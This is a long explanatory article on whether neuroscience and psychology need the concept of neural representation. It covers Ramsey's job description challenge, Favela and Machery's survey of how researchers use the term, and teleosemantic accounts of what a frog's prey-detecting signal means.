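# Neural representation: whether neuroscience and psychology still need the concept

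## What it means to say that brain activity represents something

A neural representation is a state of the brain that stands for something else, such as an edge, a face, a place or a planned movement. Neuroscientists and psychologists use the idea to explain how animals and people act on things outside the skull, including things that are out of sight or do not exist yet. The idea is at least as old as Descartes's *Treatise on Man*, published posthumously in 1664. *Locating representations in the brain*, the introduction to a collection of papers by philosophers and neuroscientists, recounts that Descartes described spirits passing through pores in the brain in patterns that represented different objects. By 1983, the linguist Noam Chomsky was defining cognitive psychology as the study of mental representations. Fallon, Ryan and colleagues, in The Transmitter's *What are we talking about?*,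 quote Chomsky's definition and complain that researchers now use the word for anything from a simple correlation to a full inner model of the world.

In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed that particular neurons in the cat's visual cortex respond selectively to a slit of light at one orientation. One such neuron might fire fastest when the slit is upright and more slowly the further it tilts. Its firing rate is a neural response, meaning the measured activity of a neuron, a group of neurons or a brain area. *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience* (Baker, Lansdell and Kording, 2021) describes the typical experiment in the field as varying a stimulus or observing a behaviour, recording from neurons, and working out how the neural activity relates to the stimulus or behaviour. Researchers then commonly say that the neuron represents the orientation of the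 slit, which raises the question of what this claim adds to the correlation between firing rate and orientation.

Saying that brain activity represents something may not mean much. An edge in the world affects a neuron in the cortex through a chain of causes: a surface reflects light, the retina absorbs it, and cells along the optic pathway pass on the effect. The neuron's firing depends on every link. *Evaluating Neural Representations* (2024), a post on a philosophy blog, defends talk of representation as a convenient way for researchers to justify studying the far end of the chain and leaving out the links between. But a physiologist could justify that without the concept, by stating that edges are the cause of interest. Most people who call the firing a representation are making a stronger claim, that it is about the edge and could be wrong about it.

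### Vehicle, content and error

Philosophers separate the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the physical thing that does the representing, such as the sound waves of a spoken sentence or the marks on paper of a written one. For a belief or a perception, it is, as *Teleosemantics* puts it, "some arrangement of neurones". The content is what the representation is about and how things must stand for it to be correct. One content can have many vehicles, since a map, a painting and a remark can all represent the same place. Content also differs from the object a representation picks out. A thought about the Tooth Fairy, for example, has content but no object.

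Both the vehicle and the content are hard to identify for the cat's neuron. Mace, in *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, points out that researchers define vehicles loosely, as neurons, spikes, or electrical or chemical processes. The content is also unclear, because the cell might represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects in the world, or a patch of visual texture.

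Smoke indicates fire and a map represents a town, but these relations differ because only the map can be wrong. Smoke is a natural sign, a term that Feser (2010) explains in a blog post on the philosopher Fred Dretske. Similarly, spots on the face are a natural sign of measles, and expanding metal is a natural sign of a rise in temperature. A natural sign indicates whatever causes it, so it cannot misrepresent anything. When a faulty doorbell rings with nobody at the door, the ringing is a sign of the fault, and only the person who gets up to answer is mistaken. If a map shows a bridge where there is none, however, the map itself is wrong. The misprint also has a cause, but the map does not represent that cause.

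If a neuron's firing means whatever causes it, in the way that smoke means fire, then it can't be mistaken. Representations such as maps can be. *Locating representations in the brain* gives the example of a walker who takes a twig for a snake. If the walker's perceptual state means whatever causes it, then it means "snake or twig", and the walker who jumped back was seeing correctly. Correlation has the same problem, since the state correlates with suitably shaped twigs as well as with snakes. Correlation also doesn't seem to be enough for representation, since tree rings correlate with the passing of years and few people would say that a tree trunk represents time. Something beyond cause and correlation has to settle what the state ought to respond to. According to *A role for representations in inflexible behavior*, the most popular proposal is biological function, which makes error a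 kind of malfunction.

### Information, usability and use

Some of the confusion about the word "representation" arises because researchers set different requirements for calling brain activity a representation. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sorts these requirements into three levels: representations as information, as usable and as used.

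On the information reading, a state *r* inside an animal represents a feature *x* of the world if *r* depends statistically on *x* and the dependence is not a coincidence. In symbols, the probability of *r* given *x*, p(*r* | *x*), changes as *x* changes. Nothing more is required, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement, and green leaves represent past sunshine. Statistical dependence runs in both directions, so causes also represent their effects. The cat's neuron meets the requirement, but so does the retina. Processing cannot add information, so the retina must carry at least as much information about which object is in view as any later stage that depends on it for input. This makes it hard to say what the later stages are for.

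The usability reading deals with this by considering the animal's goals and the format of the information. A rat searching a maze for food can use information about its location but not about the texture of the walls, unless it is trying to climb out. The format affects whether a later stage of processing could extract the information. Researchers usually test this by decoding, which means using a statistical model to infer the stimulus from recorded activity. The model is usually linear, meaning that it takes a weighted sum of the activity of many neurons. The retina's output contains information about an object's identity, but no weighted sum can extract it. Further along the visual pathway, a weighted sum is enough, because the stages in between have changed the format of the information without adding to it. However, whether information counts as usable depends on the goals and the decoder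 that the researcher has assumed, and a perfectly decodable state may have no effect on anything.

Only the use reading rules that out, because it requires the state to affect later processing or behaviour in virtue of the information it carries. Decoding cannot show this. Researchers can look for use by stimulating or silencing the neurons and seeing whether the animal's judgements change, or sometimes they can infer it from how behaviour varies with the stimulus. Causal influence alone is not enough, however. A stroke changes what an animal does, but the change isn't explained by information the stroke carries. The use reading also excludes some things worth studying. For example, someone who has memorised a foreign phrase by its sound has stored a pattern that is of almost no use to them now but will matter once they learn the language.

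Baker, Lange and colleagues decline to rank the three because each suits some kind of research. That seems right as advice about methods. But as they note, researchers often show that brain activity carries information and then interpret the result as if the brain used that information, which the experiment didn't establish.

Their example of the prism glasses shows that the information reading cannot account for misrepresentation, because it considers only how much information a response carries. A person puts on glasses that flip the image entering the eyes, and at first reaches to the left for an object that is on the right. The obvious explanation is that the person's visual system misrepresents where the object is. If *x* is the object's horizontal position, with zero straight ahead, and the visual system's response without the glasses is *r* = f(*x*), then the response with the glasses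 is *r* = f(−*x*). Flipping the sign loses no information, so anyone who knew about the prisms could recover the object's true position from *r* as precisely as before. The response depends on the position just as strongly in the wearer as in everybody else, so on the information reading the wearer's visual system represents the position just as well as everybody else's does.

The error appears when the system that controls the arm acts on *r* as it always has and sends the hand to −*x*. On the use reading, this is misuse, because the information is relevant and intact but the system does the wrong thing with it. On the usability reading, a response can be an error relative to the brain area's task. People often see faces in electrical sockets, so suppose that some brain area responds in the same way to both. As a carrier of information, it represents "face or socket" without error. But if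 its task is to pick out other human beings, its response to the socket is a mistake. On both readings, the error depends on a standard that the correlation did not contain, and philosophers disagree about whether nature or the researcher supplies that standard.

### Ramsey's job description challenge

Many things inside an animal have regular causes and useful effects without representing anything. The philosopher William Ramsey thinks that much of cognitive science no longer distinguishes such things from representations. In *Demands on a representational theory*, the opening chapter of the book *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2007) poses what he calls the job description challenge, which is to explain what a state does in a physical system that makes it function as a representation. Suppose a biologist claims to have found a pump in some organ and explains that it pumps by absorbing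 a chemical. This account of the organ may be true and useful, but the biologist is wrong to call the thing a pump, because absorbing a chemical is what a sponge does.

Ramsey uses a compass to distinguish this challenge from the problem of where content comes from. The needle's position depends on magnetic north, and that dependence fixes what the position means. But explaining how the compass serves as a representation also requires mentioning the traveller who looks at the needle to find the way. There is no traveller inside a head. A theorist who adds a small interpreter to read the neural signals has assumed the intelligence the theory was meant to explain. Without an interpreter, though, the signals may be nothing more than physical states that respond to their causes, as the needle does. A good answer has to show, in causal or computational terms, how the content of a state bears on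 what the state does.

In a later chapter, *The receptor notion and its problems*, Ramsey argues that mere detectors fail this test. Akagi, in *Representation Re-construed*, summarizes the notion under attack as the claim that a state *s* represents a state of affairs *p* if *p* regularly and reliably causes *s*. By that rule, the cat's neuron represents edges and the mechanism that closes a Venus flytrap represents prey. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, adds the immune system, which reacts consistently to infections though nobody supposes that its role is to represent them. Ramsey regards such states as relay switches. The edge affects the neuron, the neuron affects the muscles, and the explanation is complete without mentioning what the firing is about. If reliable response were enough, the claim that cognition involves representations would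 be only what Ramsey calls a "remarkably boring thesis", that some inner states have specific triggers.

A neuroscientist might answer that "representation" is a technical term here, with a meaning independent of everyday usage. Ramsey replies by imagining a theorist who calls viruses and bacteria "representations" and then claims to have a representational theory of disease. The germs do explain the illness, but calling them representations adds nothing to the explanation. People also expect certain things of a representation, above all that it can be false and so lead to faulty behaviour, and a technical sense that didn't allow for error could not meet those expectations.

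This has not persuaded everyone. Ward cites Robert Rupert, who holds that a scientific concept need not match the ordinary one, and that detectors are genuine representations when they form part of a cognitive system. Akagi suggests that scientists apply the receptor notion only to things they regard as organisms, which excludes smoke but apparently not the flytrap. The challenge is strongest against the information reading, on which a relay and a representation are the same thing, and weaker against the use reading. If the firing guides the cat's paw because it carries information about an edge, and sometimes guides it wrongly, it is hard to settle by argument whether the firing is recognisably representing or only elaborate relaying. Ramsey concedes that applying the test takes a judgement call.

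The dispute continues. Sprevak and Fallon report in *Intro to the Symposium* that John Krakauer and Ramsey have criticized recent proposals for testing empirically whether neural states represent. They claim that an explanation that mentions only causal mediators works equally well, so the standard of evidence should be higher and should include how later computations use the state.

Ramsey does think that some inner states qualify as representations. These are structural representations, which work like maps. Relations among the parts of the inner state mirror relations among the things represented, and the system uses the state as a model of those things. The philosopher Marco Facchin objects that at least some receptors satisfy even the most demanding account of what structural representations do. If he is right, Ramsey cannot count structural representations as representations while excluding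 receptors.

### Three positions and two questions

Realists hold that neural states have content whether or not anyone is interested in describing them. Deflationists hold that the vehicles, the neural states said to carry content, are real causes, and that scientists assign them content because it helps with explanation. In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies trace this view in the work of the philosopher Frances Egan. Eliminativists hold that a science of the brain or mind should drop the concept of representation. One person can take different views of different cases. Ramsey, for example, counts maps, but not detectors, as representations.

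These positions concern states of the brain. Whether people have mental representations is a separate question, though writers often conflate the two. If a woman believes that Columbus is the capital of Ohio, her belief is about Columbus and would be false if the capital were elsewhere. The belief belongs to her, not to a patch of her cortex. Baker, Lange and colleagues observe that when we say a person can represent what "unicorn" means, we may be describing a capacity that science has to explain, whereas scientists invoke representations in the brain as part of the explanation. An argument that edge-sensitive neurons are relays therefore doesn't show that the woman lacks a belief about Columbus.

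Finding representations in a system also doesn't show that it has beliefs. A system could satisfy all three readings without having a mind, and Morgan argues that even structural representations occur in plants. Inferring what a person believes from what their brain represents, or the reverse, requires a further hypothesis, such as that believing something consists in having a neural state with the same content. A philosopher can reject that hypothesis and still accept that neurons represent edges and that people have beliefs.

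## What researchers mean by the word: the survey by Favela and Machery

Philosophers mostly agree that a representation has to be capable of error. It doesn't follow that neuroscientists mean anything so demanding when they use the word. Luis Favela, who works in both philosophy and cognitive science, kept hearing other philosophers remark that everyone knew what neuroscientists meant by it. Favela and the philosopher Edouard Machery decided to find out whether this was true, as Favela recalls in a podcast discussion with Middlebrooks (2025), *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term ‘representation’?*

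*Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (Favela and Machery, 2023) reports a survey that used elicitation, a method borrowed from linguistics. The researcher describes a situation and asks people whether they would apply a word to it, rather than asking them to define the word. Favela and Machery registered their hypotheses and analyses before collecting answers.

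Favela and Machery sent 14,338 emails, mostly to academics in the United States, and also advertised on blogs, mailing lists and social media. University servers blocked many of the emails. The survey was completed by 736 people, about 5 per cent of the number of emails, so those who took part may care more about the subject than their colleagues do. Favela and Machery then excluded people who were neither researchers nor graduate students, who could not say what the survey had been about, or who had given the same number throughout. They also excluded the cognitive scientists because there were too few. That left 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers, 520 people in total. Nearly nine in ten of the neuroscientists and psychologists were in the United States.

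Each person read four short accounts of invented experiments. In a typical one, volunteers looked at alternating pictures of faces and houses while scientists recorded from the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds strongly to faces. A graph showed the activity over time. Respondents then rated how far they agreed, from 1 ("strongly agree") to 7 ("strongly disagree"), that the activity represents faces, is about them, identifies them, responds to them, processes them or carries information about them. Favela and Machery class the first three descriptions as intentional, a philosophers' term for standing for something as a sign does. "Responds to" and "processes" need only imply cause and effect. Favela and Machery included "carries information about", which could belong with either group, to see which it resembled.

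### What the respondents answered

Near the end of the survey, Favela and Machery asked, "Does cognition involve representations?", and an overwhelming majority in all three disciplines answered yes. But when the same people judged descriptions of a particular piece of brain activity, their average answer to "represents" was neither agree nor disagree. They were just as noncommittal about "is about" and "identifies", and more willing to accept "responds to", "processes" and "carries information about". Favela and Machery had predicted that scientists would treat all six verbs alike.

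The ratings for "represents" clustered around the middle of the scale, so their average was not the result of strong agreement and strong disagreement cancelling out. The ratings also differed very little between the three disciplines.

Favela and Machery used each of the four studies to test a different requirement that a precise concept of representation might impose. In three of them, half the respondents read one version of the story and half read another. For each study, η² is the share of the variation in ratings associated with the choice of verb or the version of the story. Favela and Machery counted a result as significant only if *p* was below 0.005, and treated values between 0.005 and 0.05 as suggestive.

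| What the study tested | Versions of the story | Effect of the verb | Effect of the version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | One neuron, or a whole brain area | F = 167.8, *p* < 0.001, η² = 0.2 | F = 3.5, *p* = 0.06, η² ≤ 0.001 |
| Selectivity | Activity for faces only, or for faces and houses | F = 191.4, *p* < 0.001, η² = 0.23 | F = 131.3, *p* < 0.001, η² = 0.03 |
| Function | Correlation with faces only, or also a place in a wider network | F = 150.2, *p* < 0.001, η² = 0.19 | F = 6.9, *p* = 0.009, η² = 0.002 |
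| Error | One version: a face area responds once to a house | F = 11.5, *p* < 0.001, η² = 0.02 | None |

Whether the activity came from a single neuron or a whole area made almost no difference. Favela and Machery infer that researchers have no fixed expectation about how large the vehicle of a representation should be. The results also qualify the preference for causal verbs. Among the neuroscientists, the difference between "represents" and "processes" was only suggestive, and the study detected no difference between "is about" and "processes".

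Selectivity mattered more. All three groups were more willing to accept the descriptions, taken together, when the area responded only to faces. For "represents" alone, the effect was clear among psychologists (*t* = −5.7, *p* < 0.001) but not among neuroscientists (*t* = −1.90, *p* = 0.059). Favela and Machery conclude that psychologists treat selectivity as necessary for representation, but a shift in the average rating shows only that selectivity counts for something, and even perfect selectivity did not make the psychologists confident. Neuroscientists leaned the same way, and their result does not settle whether selectivity matters to them.

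The study of function compared a face area whose activity correlated with faces and one that also belonged to a larger network for recognising them. On the philosopher Robert Cummins's account, which the study used, a part has a function if it contributes to what the larger system does. Mentioning the network slightly affected the ratings overall but had no detectable effect on those for "represents". If that is right, researchers do not require that other parts of the brain use a signal before they call it a representation. But the manipulation may have been weak, because neuroscientists know that areas of the cortex connect to other areas and may have assumed a network even when the description didn't mention one.

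In the last story, an area that normally responds to faces responds once to a house. Favela and Machery had predicted that scientists would call this a mistake. On average, the neuroscientists and psychologists declined to call it one (*p* < 0.001 for the difference from the neutral point), while the philosophers were less reluctant to do so.

### Whether the answers show confusion

In *Precis of “Investigating the Concept of Representation”*, a summary for a philosophy blog, Favela and Machery conclude that the concept of representation is both unclear and confused. They call it unclear because people who use the word commit themselves to very little about what it implies, such as how large the vehicle is or whether it has a function. They call it confused because the word covers both representations and natural signs. Scientists who won't say that brain activity misrepresents a house seem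 to be treating that activity as a natural sign.

The charge of confusion is the weaker of the two. A reader of the blog suggested that scientists might want to know more about what a brain area is doing before they say it has made a mistake. Favela and Machery conceded that their data could not rule this out, but replied that the role of the face area is well known and does not seem to include responding to houses. Still, a single stray response could easily be noise. The choice of verb also made little difference in this study, which suggests that respondents were about as unwilling to say that the area had responded wrongly as that it had represented wrongly. This looks like a general reluctance to attribute errors to the brain rather than a belief about representations in particular.

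The charge of unclarity depends on why respondents chose the middle of the scale. Middlebrooks reports that Rosa Cao, a philosopher who trained as a neuroscientist, thinks researchers use the word confidently in several ways that the survey did not capture. Cao says that in systems neuroscience, a representation is often just the current pattern of activity. People who come from computer science apply the word to anything that carries information about a stimulus, whether or not anything uses that information. A respondent who clearly understood both usages might choose 4 because the question did not specify which one applied. The clustering of answers rules out two opposed camps, but not this possibility. Favela and Machery had hoped to compare subfields, where such differences might appear, but too few neuroscientists replied.

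The wording may also have mattered. In *Commentary on Favela and Machery*, the philosopher Ben Baker points out that readers can easily take what a brain area contributes to a network to be what evolution selected it for, especially if the network is large and familiar. To separate the two, Baker suggests describing one area that plays a part in a small process found in only one species, and another that plays a part in a large and ancient process. If scientists were more willing to say that the second area "represents" something, that would suggest they care about what the activity is for, and so about whether it can go wrong. Favela and Machery, in *Reply to Ben Baker*, doubt that evolutionary wording would have changed the results, though they accept that only an experiment could show this. Richmond (2023), in *Commentary: Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological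 sciences*, adds that respondents may have hedged because the questions came from philosophers, who are known to be particular about this word.

For an earlier survey, *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion*, Vilarroya (2017) wrote to 266 researchers who had used the term in recent papers and let them answer in their own words. Half of them studied place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular spot, and the other half decoded patterns of activity from brain scans. Vilarroya asked how they intuitively defined representation, whether and how one could measure it, and whether to look for it in cells, groups of cells or networks. About 38 per cent (102 people) replied.

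Almost every respondent gave a different definition. But all except one mentioned both something neural and something in the environment, and Vilarroya thinks most would accept that the first stands for the second. Some wrote that the neural activity points to the thing in the environment, and others that it carries information about it, encodes it or mirrors it as a map does.

Like Favela and Machery's respondents, Vilarroya's did not insist that representations occur at one level of the brain, but they gave a reason. They said the right level of analysis depends on what the brain is representing, so single cells may represent one feature and whole networks another. Answers on a seven-point scale would look the same whether respondents held this considered view or had no view.

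Vilarroya also drew on the replies and the scientific literature to list conditions that a neural representation should meet. One is that the activity can still play its role when the thing it stands for is absent, as in memory and planning. Another is that an observer can identify the thing independently, and so can tell when an animal has represented a fox as a rabbit. The remark about error comes more from Vilarroya's own reasoning than from the replies, so it does not contradict what Favela and Machery found. The condition about absence, however, points to a gap in their survey. In all four of their stories the pictures were in front of the volunteers, so "represents" added little to "responds to". Scientists might have been less hesitant about "represents" if a volunteer had been remembering a face with their eyes shut, because the brain would have had no face in view to respond to.

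### Reform, elimination or tolerance

In their 2022 preprint, *The Untenable Status Quo*, Favela and Machery argued that scientists should either reform the concept of representation or eliminate it. In the published paper, they concluded more cautiously that "representation" may express an imprecise concept, and they did not favor either remedy.

To reform the concept, researchers would have to specify how a brain state must depend on what it represents, how the rest of the brain must use that state, and what distinguishes a representation from a natural sign. To eliminate it, they would have to drop it as chemists dropped phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly gave off. Neuroscientists would then report their results in terms of causes, information and the dynamics of neural activity. The survey suggests that they are already comfortable talking about causes and information.

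The published paper also gives an example of how imprecision might do harm. When people think about what a word means, brain areas that serve movement and perception sometimes become active. Some researchers take this activity to be part of how the brain represents the concept, and others regard it as incidental. Favela and Machery argue that the two sides are unlikely to settle the dispute until they say what would make the activity a representation.

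In their summary for the blog, Favela and Machery doubted that either remedy would work. Scientists take little notice of philosophers' definitions, and the word is now so common that removing it may be impractical. As a third option, they suggested accepting the imprecision and trying to understand what it does for science. They compared the word to "gene", which has remained useful in biology without a single exact meaning. Favela told Middlebrooks that a molecular biologist and a behavioural biologist can talk to each other partly because they share only a loose sense of "gene".

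This third option became more prominent in a later exchange in the journal *Mind & Language*. The neuroscientist John Krakauer believes that mental representations are real and that science has to explain them. In *Where did real representations go*, he called the option "a sad fate" for such an important concept.

By then Favela and Machery no longer agreed. Machery told Middlebrooks that he used to think philosophers should tidy up concepts, but that he had changed his mind over the previous five or six years. He said that scientists ignore the proposed definitions, or the meaning drifts until the proposal is unrecognisable. Cao mentioned temperature as a concept that scientists had reformed themselves, and Machery replied that this had taken hundreds of years. He now thinks that ideas often spread from one field to another through equivocation, and that science benefits from this. Favela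 would still prefer to "go scorched earth" and drop the word. Cao is happy for different fields to keep their different uses, provided that nobody mistakes a finding about neural information for an explanation of thought. Favela replied that if "representation" has several meanings, researchers could just name the one they intend.

That is a fair reply, and the comparison with "gene" does not fully answer it. The history of genetics shows that a science can progress with a loose central concept, but showing that the looseness helped would take evidence about how biologists worked together. The survey contains no such evidence for "representation", since it recorded how individuals rated sentences and not how they talked to colleagues. Machery himself described the idea as a gambit. He also named a drawback, that even an almost empty use of the word inclines researchers towards some models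 of the brain and away from others.

Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, defend ambiguity on grounds other than its benefits. They argue that scientists cannot yet make the concept precise because they do not know what a successful explanation of perception, memory or decision-making will look like. It might refer to single neurons, to networks or to changes in activity over time. But scientists' aim of explaining how the nervous system produces these capacities already guides how they use the word. For example, neurons in the retina respond to pressure as well as to light, which is why you see spots of light when you press on your closed eye. Scientists still describe those neurons as representing light, because light is what matters for explaining vision. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa do reject talk of representation that serves only a researcher's career,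 or that does not help explain a cognitive capacity.

One reader of their argument asked how scientists will recognise success if they cannot say in advance what it looks like. This seems too strict, since people can often recognise a good explanation without specifying its form beforehand. The same reader also objected that no number of correlations will ever settle what a neuron's firing means, which is harder to answer. More experiments may well show whether neurons or networks provide the explanation, so it makes sense to leave that part of the concept open. It is much less clear that more recordings would show whether brain activity can be mistaken.

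Richmond mainly objects to drawing any remedy from the survey. Favela and Machery found that scientists cannot confidently sort brain activity into representations and everything else. This is a reason to reform or abandon the concept only if its purpose is sorting, and Richmond argues that scientific concepts have many other uses. Researchers who study misinformation borrow models from the study of viruses, and engineers model traffic as a fluid. You could not learn how useful the traffic model is by asking the engineers whether traffic is a fluid. *Experimental philosophy of science* (2026) extends the argument by listing other uses of concepts, such as directing attention, suggesting questions and helping laboratories understand one another.

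Richmond's objection to the inference succeeds, but Richmond does not offer it as a defence of representation. Nobody who models traffic as a fluid believes that it is one, whereas most survey respondents said that cognition involves representations. If "represents" works only as "fluid" does in the traffic model, they should not take that answer literally. A useful analogy would also not settle disputes about whether something is a representation, such as whether activity in the brain's movement areas represents the concept or is a by-product.

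*Experimental philosophy of science* also describes a way one could test whether a concept is useful. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo described the functions of a simple system to one group of people and its mechanism to another, and found that the two groups then reasoned differently about what caused what. The same method would work with neuroscientists. One group would read that a set of neurons represents faces and another that it responds to them, and both would then predict what the neurons do when the face disappears.

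## A frog's response to flies: what fixes the content of a neural signal

The scientists in Favela and Machery's survey tended not to call it a mistake when a face area responded to a house. Anyone who does call it a mistake needs an account of what the area was supposed to respond to. Since the 1980s philosophers have looked for such an account in biology, testing their proposals on the example of a frog that snaps at things that aren't flies. The frog can't tell us what it took the thing to be, so the answer has to come from facts about its nervous system, surroundings and history.

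### What frogs and toads respond to

Physiologists used to study the frog's eye by shining small spots of light on it. Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959), in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, argued that this was the wrong stimulus for an animal that uses its eyes to find food and avoid predators. In their experiments, each frog lay still on a cork platform under a moist cloth, with an aluminium hemisphere in front of one eye. The researchers used a magnet behind the hemisphere to move discs, squares and other objects across its inner surface, while an electrode recorded from single fibres of the optic nerve or from their endings in the tectum, the main visual area of the frog's brain.

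They found four main kinds of fibre. One responds to sharp edges, moving or still, one only to moving edges, and one to dimming. The fourth kind, which they called convexity detectors, responds to small dark objects with a curved boundary. Such a fibre fired when an object three degrees across or less (the full moon spans about half a degree) moved through its receptive field, the patch of the scene to which it is sensitive. The straight edge of a large dark square had no effect, but a corner of the square did. When the group waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the eye, the fibre did not fire. It fired vigorously when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together. They said they were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

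The frog's behaviour fits this description. Lettvin and colleagues report that a frog will starve when surrounded by food that doesn't move, and will leap at any object the size of an insect or worm that moves like one. But the frogs lay still during the recordings, so the recordings show what the fibres respond to, but not whether their firing makes a frog snap.

Jörg-Peter Ewert came closer to showing that in toads. His review *Neuroethology of releasing mechanisms* describes how a hunting toad turns towards its prey, approaches, fixes its gaze on it and snaps. Ewert moved black cardboard shapes past toads at a constant speed and counted how often the toads tried to catch them. Lengthening a small square along its direction of travel, so that it moved like a worm, made the toads respond more, up to a limit. Lengthening it across the direction of travel made them respond less, and they avoided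 large squares.

Some cells in the toad's tectum respond most strongly to the same stimuli. Ewert's group recorded from one in a freely moving toad while a 2.5 by 20 millimetre bar moved past it. When the bar moved lengthwise, the cell fired a burst of spikes just before the toad turned towards it, but when the bar moved broadside, the cell hardly fired and the toad ignored it. After the researchers damaged the pretectum, a neighbouring region that normally inhibits such cells, the cell fired strongly in response to the broadside bar and the toad turned towards that too. Experience can also change what toads treat as prey. Toads repeatedly fed mealworms by hand began to treat large moving objects, including the experimenter's hand, as prey.

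No type of retinal cell in frogs or toads responds to prey alone, and later stages of processing have to combine the output of several types. The frog therefore has no single "fly detector" in its eye, though philosophers often write as if it did. They can still ask what fixes the content of whatever neural state triggers the frog's snap.

### Fly, food or small dark thing

Suppose an experimenter rolls a lead pellet past a frog, and the frog's tongue shoots out. The neural signal was false if it means "fly" or "food", but true if it means "small dark moving thing", even though the frog caught nothing edible. Frogs also snap at dangled scraps of meat. Because meat is food but isn't a fly, the signal in that case is true if it means "food" and false if it means "fly".

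The theory that a signal means whatever causes it implies that the frog is not mistaken when it responds to a pellet or a shadow, just as it implied that the walker who took a twig for a snake was not mistaken. Each new cause of a false alarm is added to the signal's content, which becomes "fly or pellet or shadow" and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* discusses this difficulty as part of the disjunction problem.

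Requiring the cause to be reliable doesn't rule out pellets, because a pellet of the right size and speed sets off the signal as reliably as a fly does. Counting only causes found in the frog's natural surroundings would rule out pellets, but it wouldn't settle whether the signal represents flies, small dark moving things or patterns of light on the retina. Each fly there is also a small dark moving thing, and it affects the frog by producing a pattern of light on the retina.

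Teleological theories of content, or teleosemantics, add a biological function. On the usual account, a part's function is what earlier parts of its kind did that led natural selection, or a similar process such as learning, to preserve them. Hearts have the function of pumping because pumping kept ancestral animals alive. They also thump, but that isn't why animals have them. A diseased heart that can't pump still has this function, so a function sets a standard that a part can fail to meet. The theories disagree about which part's function fixes the content of a signal, and how.

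### Dretske: what the signal was recruited to indicate

Fred Dretske begins with indication, a strict version of the relation between smoke and fire. A state R indicates a condition C if, given certain background conditions, the probability of C given R is 1. If pellets as well as flies set off the frog's signal, the signal indicates only that a fly or a pellet is present.

An inner state can misrepresent things once it has acquired the function of indicating something. Rupert, in *Representation and Mental Representation*, illustrates this with a person whose inner state responds to cows and sometimes to horses. The state comes to control a movement, such as fetching a milking stool, because the movement succeeds when a cow is there. That success strengthens the connection between the state and the movement, and gives the state the function of indicating cows. If a horse later triggers the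 state, the state misrepresents the horse as a cow.

Dretske also wanted to explain how content could affect behaviour. A soprano's high note may shatter a glass, but the meaning of the words plays no part. Similarly, the electrical properties of a neural state seem enough to explain why a muscle contracts. Dretske answered that content explains why the state is connected to the movement. The state now triggers the movement because of its physical properties, but it acquired that connection because of what it indicated during learning.

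Ewert's hand-fed toads look like good candidates for this kind of recruitment, since they learned through reward to respond to a moving hand. Even so, it is unclear what their signal has acquired the function of indicating, because the toads saw a hand but were rewarded with a mealworm.

Dretske noticed a similar difficulty in some ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull the bacteria along the earth's magnetic field and so down into the low-oxygen water they need. A bar magnet held above them can draw them up to their deaths. This looks like misrepresentation if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen. But their function could just as plausibly be to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they still do correctly. The same question arises about whether the frog's signal represents flies or patterns of light.

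To solve it, Dretske proposed that only animals able to learn new ways of detecting something can represent it determinately. If an animal can always add another route to the same distant object, there is no fixed list of nearer causes that its signal could mean instead. Barry Loewer objected that an animal stops learning when it dies, so the list is fixed. The proposal also denies determinate content to innate signals such as the frog's. Dretske later stopped requiring learning for content in general, but still required it for content that explains behaviour. Jerry Fodor raised a further problem. If a state must indicate flies perfectly for learning or evolution to recruit it as a sign of flies, it must never respond to anything else during the recruitment period, which is unlikely in real animals. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, concluded that Dretske's attempt to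 join correlation to function fails, although parts of the failure point towards a better theory.

### Millikan: what the user of the signal needs

Ruth Millikan avoids the demand for perfect indication by looking at what happens after the signal. She distinguishes the producer of a signal from its consumer, the system that uses it. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, the consumers are the other beavers, which dive for cover. *Teleosemantics* applies the same idea to monkeys that run into trees at one alarm call and look up at another. The first call means that there is a leopard and the second that there is an eagle, because each response helps the monkeys survive when that predator is present.

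In the frog, the consumer is the system that controls prey-catching. Millikan finds the signal's content by asking what had to be true on the past occasions when using the signal helped that system do its job. Snapping fed ancestral frogs only when there was food where they snapped, so the signal means roughly "frog food there". It can have this content even if it was often wrong, as long as it was right often enough for frogs to benefit. On this account, a frog is in error when it snaps at a pellet but not when it snaps at dangled meat.

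Critics reply that past success depended on much more than food, since an infected fly or a nearby crow might have killed the frog. If content includes everything that past success required, the signal means something like "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan answers a related worry, about oxygen and gravity, by limiting content to conditions that vary with the signal. This excludes gravity, which is always present, but it is less clear that it excludes infection, which differs from one fly to the next.

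Paul Pietroski raises a different objection with his story of the kimu. These animals are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them an inner state that responds to red. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb a hill to look at the rising sun. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. Pietroski thinks the state obviously represents red. On Millikan's theory, it means that there are fewer snorf this way, even in a kimu that has never met a snorf and would follow a red flag into a crowd of them. Millikan accepts this result. She asks how else a tortoise could represent something as food, since nobody can see that a thing is nutritious.

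### Neander: what the visual system can respond to

Karen Neander argues that a signal's content depends on the function of the system that produces it. A visual system has the function of entering certain states in response to certain causes. On Collier's summary in *Seeing Past Causes*, a simple perceptual state has the content F if and only if it has the function of being caused by F. Natural selection can favour a response only if ancestral animals were capable of it. If you changed a fly's nutritional value without changing how it looked, the frog's visual system would respond just as before, so evolution can't have selected it for responding to nutrition. The system is sensitive to size, darkness and movement, so the signal means "small dark moving thing". For the same reason, the kimu's inner state means red on this view.

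Light reaching the retina also causes the signal, so Neander needs a reason to exclude it from the signal's content. She points out that the visual system responds to the object by responding to the light, not the other way round. Evolution favoured the response to light because it was a way of responding to small dark moving things, so the signal represents those.

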